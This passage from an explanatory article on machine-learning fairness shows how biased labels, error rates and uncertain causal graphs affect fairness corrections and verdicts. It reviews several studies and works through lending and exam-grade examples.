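*Targeted Approaches Against Discrimination* (Lenders, 2024) describes how volunteers' rankings were turned into labels. Each volunteer saw profiles of four boys and four girls, with eight facts about each, and ranked them by expected performance. Some volunteers saw only the profiles. Others first saw either three sample students, two boys with low grades and a girl with a high one, or a graph suggesting that risk factors such as absences harm boys' results more than girls'. In an earlier pilot study, Lenders swapped the sex on otherwise identical profiles and found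 that some students received lower predicted grades when presented as boys. The final labels mark the two students each volunteer ranked lowest as failing and the two ranked highest as passing.

| | Boys | Girls |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the exam | 346 of 428 (81%) | 361 of 428 (84%) |
| Marked as passing in the biased labels | 248 of 428 (58%) | 324 of 428 (76%) |
| Passes marked as fails | 105 of 346 (30%) | 54 of 361 (15%) |
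| Fails marked as passes | 7 of 82 (9%) | 17 of 67 (25%) |

The last two rows contain the four error probabilities that the program needs. Suppose the classifier gives a boy and a girl each an 80 percent chance of passing, and both have a biased label of "fail". With these rates, the probability of having really passed is 57 percent for the boy and 44 percent for the girl, so training discounts the boy's label more heavily.

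Not all of these errors come from prejudice. Marking at least two of every eight students as failing produces some errors, because only 17 percent really failed. The volunteers were also not teachers and knew little about the students. Still, the errors come from real people's judgements, which makes this a harder test than a simulation.

Adriaensen and colleagues trained classifiers on the biased labels and compared the predictions with the exam results. Their own classifier had a higher F1 score (which combines precision and recall) than the three standard methods, and the gap it predicted between boys and girls was close to the real one. It trailed the classifier trained on true results by more than it had in the simulations, probably because of biases the program didn't include.

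Simpler programs worked better. One assumed that nobody marked a failing student as passing, and another that the labels for girls were correct. Both assumptions are false according to the table, yet both raised the F1 score. Adriaensen and colleagues suggest that the rates for failing students were unreliable, since only 67 girls and 82 boys failed, or that a classifier has trouble learning the little that the program leaves unexplained.

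Lenders's search for the students whom the biased labels harmed most suggests another improvement. It found that many of the wrong "fail" labels went to students who studied for less than two hours. Subtracting the boys in this group from the total gives the figures for girls:

| Wrongly marked as failing | Boys | Girls |
|---|---|---|
| Less than two hours of study | 66 of 184 (36%) | 28 of 88 (32%) |
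| More study | 39 of 244 (16%) | 26 of 340 (8%) |

Study time matters more here than sex, and boys are much more likely to be in the first row. A program with one pair of error rates for each sex doesn't capture this, so a version with separate rates for students who study little would be worth trying.

### Why biased labels reward the wrong methods

The standard methods appeared to do better than the program when scored against the biased labels. As in the earlier experiment on the Adult data, this scoring rewards a model for reproducing the labels' errors. The biased labels agree with the exam results for 673 of the 856 students, so a model that predicted every exam result correctly would score only 79 percent, while one that reproduced the volunteers' labels, errors included, would score 100 percent.

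Lenders tested four fairness methods on the dataset and found the same problem. Relabelling and a training method that enforces demographic parity brought the pass rates of boys and girls closer together. Both looked effective when measured against the biased labels but lost accuracy when measured against the exam results. Lenders calls this window dressing, because the methods made the pass rates more equal without ensuring that the right students passed.

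*ABCFair* (Defrance, Buyl and De Bie, 2024) is a larger comparison of ten methods on the same data. Fairer predictions were less accurate when measured against the biased labels but more accurate when measured against the exam results, which served as the true labels. The methods with the best trade-off between fairness and accuracy on the biased labels did worse on the true ones.

The two comparisons disagree about whether fairness methods improve accuracy on the exam results, which isn't surprising with so few students and different sets of methods. A rule that passed everybody would be right for 83 percent of students and have no gap between boys and girls, so a method could improve both accuracy and fairness just by passing more people.

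### Photographs with cleaned labels

Adriaensen and colleagues also tried the method on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs with labels such as "smiling" and "blurry". Other researchers had found that the labels were inconsistent and had corrected the one for whether the person's mouth is slightly open. Training on the corrected labels instead of the originals improved the F1 score by 10.18 percent.

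The corrected labels for whether someone's mouth is open make it possible to check the method on images, even though this label has little to do with fairness. The labelling errors were related to whether the person was smiling, whether they had high cheekbones and whether the image was blurry. Adriaensen and colleagues treated each of these in turn as the sensitive attribute. A program for any one of them achieved part of the possible improvement. A program that applied all three mechanisms one after another did much better on both F1 score and the gaps between groups.

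This is encouraging for problems in which several things affect how people label data. But the three attributes, in the paper's words, "turn out to be correlated" with the errors, which nobody could have known without the corrected labels. An analyst with a new collection of images would have to correct a sample by hand to find out which attributes to include.

### Where the error rates come from

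As with the correction formulas, the error rates have to come from earlier studies or from a small sample with true values. Adriaensen and colleagues calculate the size of that sample with Hoeffding's inequality, a general limit on how far a sample average is likely to stray from the truth. To estimate a rate within ε of its true value with confidence γ, the sample needs

n ≥ ln(2 / (1 − γ)) / (2ε²)

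For an error of at most 10 percentage points with 95 percent confidence, n is about 184. To estimate how often clerks miss women's repayments, the bank needs 184 women who really repaid. Since 60 percent of women repay, it has to check about 310 women's loans. To estimate with the same precision how often clerks record a woman's default as a repayment, it needs 184 women who really defaulted, which means checking about 460 loans. Halving the permitted error quadruples each sample.

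The formula is cautious because it covers the worst case. If the true rate is near 0.25, about 72 women who repaid are enough by the usual approximation. For the students, even the complete dataset is small. With 67 girls who failed, the same formula guarantees only that the error is at most 17 points, which fits the suspicion that those rates were unreliable.

An error of 10 points in the assumed bias rate may not matter much. In a simulation with a true bias probability of 0.3, Adriaensen and colleagues found that accuracy was highest when the program used the right value and fell only slightly for values nearby. In the lending example, the true score for people with stable jobs is 0.8. A classifier without sex as an input gives them 0.77 if the analyst sets the rate of missed repayments at 0.15, and 0.82 if they set it at 0.35. The error stays small because men and women share a score,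 and the men's records are correct. If the classifier also has sex as an input, the men's records no longer limit the error in the women's score, and the same two mistakes give women with stable jobs a score of 0.71 or 0.92.

Training can't find the error rates along with the classifier, because the loss depends only on the probability of what the file shows, and many combinations of error rates and scores give the same probability. If h has sex as an input, one of these combinations is the biased classifier, with a score of 0.6 for women with stable jobs and no missed repayments. Leaving sex out of h rules out that combination but not all the other wrong ones.

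### Methods that don't need a graph

Two recent methods are meant to spare the analyst from specifying a mechanism. In *FairPFN*, Robertson, Hollmann and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer, the kind of neural network behind language models, on about 1.5 million simulated causal models. Each simulation produced a dataset in which a sensitive attribute affected the other variables. The researchers then removed all the arrows leaving the attribute and recalculated the outcomes. The transformer learned to predict these fair outcomes from the biased data. To use it, an analyst supplies a dataset and marks the sensitive column.

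On 40 percent of 600 simulated test datasets, no competing method was both fairer and more accurate than FairPFN, although some competitors had access to the true causal model. On census data and law school records, the average effect of race on FairPFN's predictions was below 0.01, and its accuracy was close to that of an ordinary model. These two results depend on causal graphs that Robertson and colleagues had to assume to measure the effect, and on recorded labels that may be biased. Removing the effect of race from the law school predictions made them more strongly correlated with sex. FairPFN behaves like an ordinary classifier if another variable in the data influences the sensitive attribute.

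FairPFN still can't distinguish between mechanisms that produce the same data. Its training target removes every effect of sex on repayment, whether clerks invented the defaults or high interest rates caused them. If the defaults were real, its repayment predictions are too high for a bank that has to budget for losses.

*CausalPre* (Zheng, Jiang and Tan, 2025) rebuilds the training data instead. The analyst sorts the columns into roles, including sensitive attributes, attributes that may legitimately affect the decision, and attributes that may not, but doesn't draw a graph. CausalPre approximately preserves the relationships among the features and draws new labels that depend only on the permitted columns. On a census dataset with 196,130 rows, rebuilding the data took less than two minutes. It reduced a measure of discrimination by 59 to 77 percent, depending on the classifier, and lowered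 predictive performance by less than 0.7 percent.

Zheng and colleagues measured that performance on unmodified test labels, so the small loss doesn't show how well the models would predict unbiased outcomes. In the lending example, drawing new labels from job status alone has the same effect as deleting the sex variable, and it leads to the same errors under label bias and measurement bias.

Both methods can be useful when nobody can find out how the data went wrong. A bank that still has its old statements should check a few hundred loans first, because that can show whether the missing repayments exist.

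## Testing how far a wrong graph misleads

A correction for bias can fail because the error rates are wrong, the graph lacks an arrow or a common cause, or a different mechanism produced the data. As the label bias example showed, an error rate that is 10 points off usually does limited damage if the graph is right. Mistakes in the graph are harder to notice because the calculation still runs and the totals may look right.

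### Correcting for the wrong mechanism

Take the historical bias data again. Employers have left only 150 of the 500 women with stable jobs, and the clerks' records are accurate. An analyst sees that women repay at a rate of 0.52 and men at 0.6, blames the clerks, and assumes that both groups truly repay equally often. Then 0.6 × (1 − m) = 0.52, so the clerks seem to miss 13 percent of women's repayments. A colleague instead borrows the figure of 25 percent from another bank. Dividing the recorded rates by one minus the miss rate gives these scores:

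| Women | Actual repayment rate | FiND world | Label correction, 13% | Label correction, 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable job (150) | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.92 | 1.07 |
| No stable job (350) | 0.4 | 0.514 | 0.46 | 0.53 |
| All (500) | 0.52 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.69 |

With 13 percent, the average equals both the men's rate and the women's rate in the FiND world. But the correction adds 40 repayments that never happened and assigns about 18 of them to women with stable jobs, whereas in the FiND world all 40 would come from women without stable jobs. A bank that lends above 0.85 would then accept women with stable jobs and reject men with stable jobs, although both groups repay equally often.

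With 25 percent, one score is above 1, which is impossible and should alert the analyst. With a neural network whose output can't exceed 1, the analyst wouldn't get this warning. The score of 0.53 looks plausible but would lead to losses. With the earlier gains and losses of $100 a loan, the bank would lend to all 350 women without stable jobs, expecting a profit of about $2,300 but losing $7,000.

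The opposite mistake is to trust the records when the clerks are at fault. This hurts the women instead, because the bank turns away good borrowers and never learns that they would have repaid.

### Leaving out an arrow

Kareem and Çeliktaş (2026), in *Causal Evidentiary Governance for High-Risk Machine Learning Systems*, simulated 10,000 loan applicants and built in direct discrimination against women. They then measured how many decisions would change if the applicant's sex changed along the forbidden paths only. With the correct graph, 43 percent would change. Leaving out the direct arrow from sex to the outcome cut this to 1.2 percent, so the audit missed almost all of the discrimination. Adding an arrow that didn't belong raised it only slightly, to 44.5 percent.

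Omitting an arrow almost by definition makes the measure miss any effect along it, because the measure follows the arrows in the graph. The result for the unnecessary arrow comes from a single test, but both results support the earlier advice to keep a doubtful arrow.

### Sensitivity analysis step by step

An analyst who can't rule out a bias can ask how much it would matter. Statisticians call this sensitivity analysis. Kilbertus, Ball and colleagues (2019), in *The Sensitivity of Counterfactual Fairness to Unmeasured Confounding*, trace it back at least to Jerome Cornfield's work on smoking and lung cancer. For a fairness metric, the procedure is as follows:

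1. Add the suspected bias to the graph.
2. Choose a number that describes its strength, such as the share of wrong labels, and set an upper limit.
3. Find the lowest and highest values of the metric among all the situations that fit both the data and the limit.
4. Raise the limit until the verdict changes, and ask people who know the case whether a bias that strong is plausible.

Suppose a bank approves everyone with a stable job, and the two groups look identical in its file. The men's records are correct. The bank suspects either that up to 50 of the 500 women have the wrong repayment label or that up to 50 women are missing from the file:

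| | Approval rate | Approved among true repayers | Repayment rate of those approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| Women, up to 50 labels wrong | 0.50 | 0.57 to 0.80 | 0.60 to 1.00 |
| Women, up to 50 missing | 0.45 to 0.55 | 0.57 to 0.71 | 0.67 to 0.83 |

The lowest value in the middle column, 0.57, arises if 50 of the rejected women recorded as defaulters really repaid. In that case, the bank approved 200 of 350 repayers rather than 200 of 300. People missing from the data can change the approval rate, but wrong labels can't, because the rate doesn't depend on the label.

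Further assumptions narrow the ranges. If the clerks miss repayments but never invent them, the true positive rate is at most 250/350, or 0.71. If they also miss repayments at random, the rate is exactly 0.67, however many they miss. These narrower results come from the assumptions rather than from new data about borrowers, so they may be wrong if the assumptions are.

### How little bias overturns a fairness verdict

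In *The Fragility of Fairness*, Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues (2024) automated this procedure. The only data their program needs are each person's group, label and prediction. The analyst supplies a graph and a limit, and the program searches for the lowest and highest values of the metric across the causal models that fit the data. It treats the features as unobserved, so it allows for many ways they could link the group, the label and the errors.

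Fawkes and colleagues distinguish three biases. With a proxy label, the recorded outcome Ỹ differs from the true outcome Y, and the limit is on the share of people for whom the two differ. With selection bias, the limit is on the share of the population missing from the data. The third bias comes from an organisation's own policies, such as a bank charging one group more interest and so lowering its repayment rate. They reviewed standard fairness datasets and judged that every one had at least one of these biases and about 60 percent had all three.

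The experiments trained logistic regression, naive Bayes and decision tree models on 14 datasets to satisfy various fairness metrics. Demographic parity was the most robust. Metrics based on the outcome rate among people with the same prediction, which are close to calibration, were the least robust, and error-rate metrics were in between. The lending table shows the same order for wrong labels.

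In the most striking case, a model trained on the Adult census data satisfied equalized odds, but when Fawkes and colleagues allowed for 5 percent proxy labels and 5 percent of the population missing, the gap between the groups could reach the metric's maximum value. This can happen because the limit is a percentage of everyone, while an error rate may be calculated from only a few people. If a file of 1,000 borrowers contained only 40 women recorded as repaying, wrong labels for 5 percent of the file, or 50 people, could account for all 40.

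These are worst cases, in which the errors fall on the people whose labels affect the verdict most, so the result doesn't show that most fairness verdicts are false. It is still a strong reason not to certify a model on equalized odds without evidence about the labels. It doesn't justify switching to demographic parity, which is robust to wrong labels only because it doesn't take repayment into account.

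Fawkes and colleagues also reproduced an earlier analysis of COMPAS. The range of possible error rates changed a lot depending on whether they assumed all mistakes in the label were undetected offences or all were false convictions. They advise analysts to start with as few assumptions as possible and then add them one at a time, to see which ones most affect the result.

### Hidden common causes

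Kilbertus and colleagues had earlier done a sensitivity analysis for counterfactual fairness. They returned to the American law students whose first-year grades Kusner and colleagues had predicted. In the assumed graph, race (A) influences a student's earlier grades (G) and admission test score (L), and grades influence the score:

A → G → L, with A → L

The predictor uses only the residuals, the parts of grades (G) and test scores (L) that their parents in the graph don't predict, so it is counterfactually fair if the graph is right. But an unrecorded factor, such as private tutoring, could raise both G and L. Their noise would then be correlated, and the analyst would overestimate how much grades influence test scores.

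To find out how much this matters, Kilbertus and colleagues assume a correlation, refit the causal model with it, and compute the grades and score each student would have had with a different race. They then feed these values into the original predictor and measure unfairness as the average squared change in its predictions.

On the law school data, unfairness rose quickly at small correlations, stayed fairly level between about 0.1 and 0.9, and rose again near 1. The researchers suspect that the early rise came from a slight misfit of the model and the late one from numerical problems. They also predicted the health of British National Health Service staff from their satisfaction with their job, manager and organisation. Three pairs of variables in that data could share hidden causes, so the researchers used an algorithm to search for the worst combination. In both cases, the unfairness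 stayed below that of a model that used every variable and a model that left out only race. The figures aren't exactly comparable, because the researchers scored those two models by how far their predictions were from the fair model's.

A linear version of the graph suggests why the damage was limited. Let a be the effect of race on earlier grades, and suppose the noise in grades and the noise in the score are equally large and have correlation p. The regression then overstates the effect of grades on the score by p, which adds ap to the estimated effect of race through grades. It also understates the direct effect of race by ap. The two errors cancel, so the predictor stays counterfactually fair for any p, as long as race shares no hidden cause with the other variables.

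An analyst who wants to remove only the direct effect has no such protection. If a is −0.5 and p is 0.3, the estimated direct effect is 0.15 too high, so a real penalty of 0.15 on the test score would be estimated as zero. Hidden common causes are therefore a particular worry for people who treat some causal paths as fair and others as unfair.

### When the right graph still leaves a range

Even a complete and correct graph may not determine a counterfactual. In the historical bias data, 250 of the 500 women would have a stable job as men, and 150 have one as women. So at least 100 of the 350 women without a stable job would have one as men. The number could be as high as 250, if none of the 150 women with a stable job would have one as men. At the usual repayment rates, the counterfactual score of a woman without a stable job is therefore between 0.514 and 0.686. A bank with a threshold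 of 0.65 can't tell from this range whether she would qualify.

Computing such a range is called partial identification. If we assume, as before, that every woman with a stable job would also have one as a man, the range narrows to a single value, 0.514.

*Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* does this for larger graphs by sampling thousands of complete causal models that fit the data and reporting the interval containing 95 percent of the results. In the COMPAS data, the outcome was whether the tool gave a defendant a risk score above 5. For race, the effect of common causes, such as where people live, was between 23 and 28 percentage points. For age, the direct effect could be between a reduction of 24 points and almost none, and the interval for common causes was 42 points wide.

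The narrow interval for race depends on the graph, which has no causal path from race to the score. Common causes therefore have to explain the whole observed gap of 25 points, and COMPAS counts as counterfactually fair with respect to race. Neither conclusion would follow if unequal policing gave Black defendants longer criminal records, as Chiappa and Isaac's graph allows. The interval covers only uncertainty about the numbers within one graph, so an analyst has to repeat the calculation with other graphs to cover uncertainty about the arrows.

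### Graphs known only in outline

Analysts who can't draw an arrow between every pair of variables may still know how groups of variables relate. A bank could put salary, contract type and days worked into one group called employment. *Fairness under Graph Uncertainty* (Chikahara, 2026) uses graphs of such groups to train models. An algorithm infers the links between groups from the data but leaves some without a direction. Which variables the analyst must adjust for when estimating the effect of the sensitive attribute depends on those directions, so the method lists the possible adjustments, computes the unfairness under each one and penalises the largest value during training.

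On the German Credit data, this cut a measure of unfairness from 0.173 to 0.065, while the area under the curve fell only from 0.762 to 0.760. A method that needed a graph of the individual variables cut unfairness to 0.082. On the Adult data, the two methods had nearly equal unfairness, at 0.014 and 0.015.

The approach is promising for datasets with many columns, but it assumes that no hidden variable influences two of the features. To measure unfairness on the real datasets, Chikahara also had to take complete graphs from earlier work, so an error in those graphs would affect the results.

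### Fairness practices across equivalent graphs

Monjezi, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of Fairness Practices*, tested whether common fairness advice holds when the graph is uncertain. They ran discovery algorithms on six datasets, took the graphs that the algorithms couldn't distinguish, and generated artificial data from each. Then they searched for pairs of artificial datasets on which the same practice had different effects on the gap in true positive rates.

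On the Adult data, deleting the sex variable narrowed the gap by 0.13 under one graph and widened it by 0.09 under another. The paper's results table gives different figures for this case, but it also shows effects in both directions for two of the three learning algorithms. Group thresholds gave consistent results in only 5 of 15 combinations of dataset and algorithm, and calibrated equalized odds, a related method, did so in 2.

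The direction of the arrows probably did not cause these differences. Equivalent graphs can produce the same joint distribution, and the gap depends only on that distribution. If the fitted models had reproduced the data perfectly, deleting sex would have had the same effect under both graphs. The differences must come from the fitting, which used simple formulas and many sets of weights for each graph. One of the disputed arrows ran between sex and occupation, and the rule that nothing in the data influences sex would have settled its direction. The study still shows that a modest change in the data can reverse the effect of a standard fairness practice.

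### When people draw different graphs

Some doubt about the graph comes from disagreement between people. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) points out that experts may not agree. Kareem and Çeliktaş had two experts draw a credit graph independently. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the experts scored 0.81 on which arrows existed and 0.74 on which were acceptable.

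Álvarez (2026), in *Implementing Causal Perception*, shows what one disputed arrow can do. Two simulated loan officers assess the same 300 applicants from the German Credit data. Their graphs are identical except that one has a direct arrow from sex to credit risk. Each officer approves applicants whose predicted chance of being a good risk is at least 0.70:

| | Women approved | Men approved | Gap | Area under the curve |
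|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the direct arrow | 24.0% | 83.3% | 59 points | 0.563 |
| Without it | 43.8% | 60.8% | 17 points | 0.555 |

The officers reach different decisions on 65 applicants, more than a fifth of the total. An auditor looking only at accuracy would see almost no difference between the officers.

The officers are statistical models, and both predict little better than guessing. The choice of threshold probably exaggerates the conflict too, because many applicants are close to 0.70. When Álvarez set everyone's sex to the same value, the two sets of predictions were only about four percentage points apart. The data could hardly settle the dispute, since the estimated weight of the disputed arrow was 0.383 and a weight of almost zero was within the margin of error.

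Álvarez argues against merging such graphs into one, because each represents a view of the world and there may be no true graph to find. This is convincing when people disagree about whether a path is acceptable, but less so for a dispute about clerks, which the old bank statements can resolve.

The bank can check whether the analysts' disagreement about the cause affects its decision. For women with stable jobs, an analyst who blames the clerks predicts a 0.8 probability of repayment, and one who blames high interest rates predicts 0.6. Both would approve these women if the bank lends above 0.5, but if it lends above 0.65, only the first would, so the bank should pay for an audit before deciding.

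### What to report

Zanna and colleagues propose publishing a "Causal Card" with each fairness claim. The card lists the graphs considered, the main assumptions and omissions, and the findings that depend on the choice of model. Kareem and Çeliktaş add that a lender should commit to a numbered version of its graph before using the model. Otherwise the lender could answer a complaint by choosing a graph that clears the lender.

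For the lending example with strict clerks and a threshold of 0.65, a short report could look like this:

| What to report | Entry |
|---|---|
| The graph | X → Y → Ỹ ← A. The rival explanation is that higher interest lowers women's actual repayments. |
| The unbiased world | The repayments that borrowers really made |
| The source of each error rate | Missed repayments by women: 25 percent, give or take 10 points, from the statements of 72 women who repaid. Defaults recorded as repaid: none, by assumption. Errors in men's records: none, by assumption. |
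| The range of results | Women with a stable job score 0.71 to 0.92, and women without one score 0.35 to 0.46. Under the rival explanation, the scores are 0.6 and 0.3. |
| The choice | Lend to women with a stable job |
| What would change the choice | Clerks miss fewer than 8 percent of repayments by women with stable jobs. Or they miss only 15 percent but also record more than about 14 percent of women's defaults as repaid. Or the statements support the rival explanation. |
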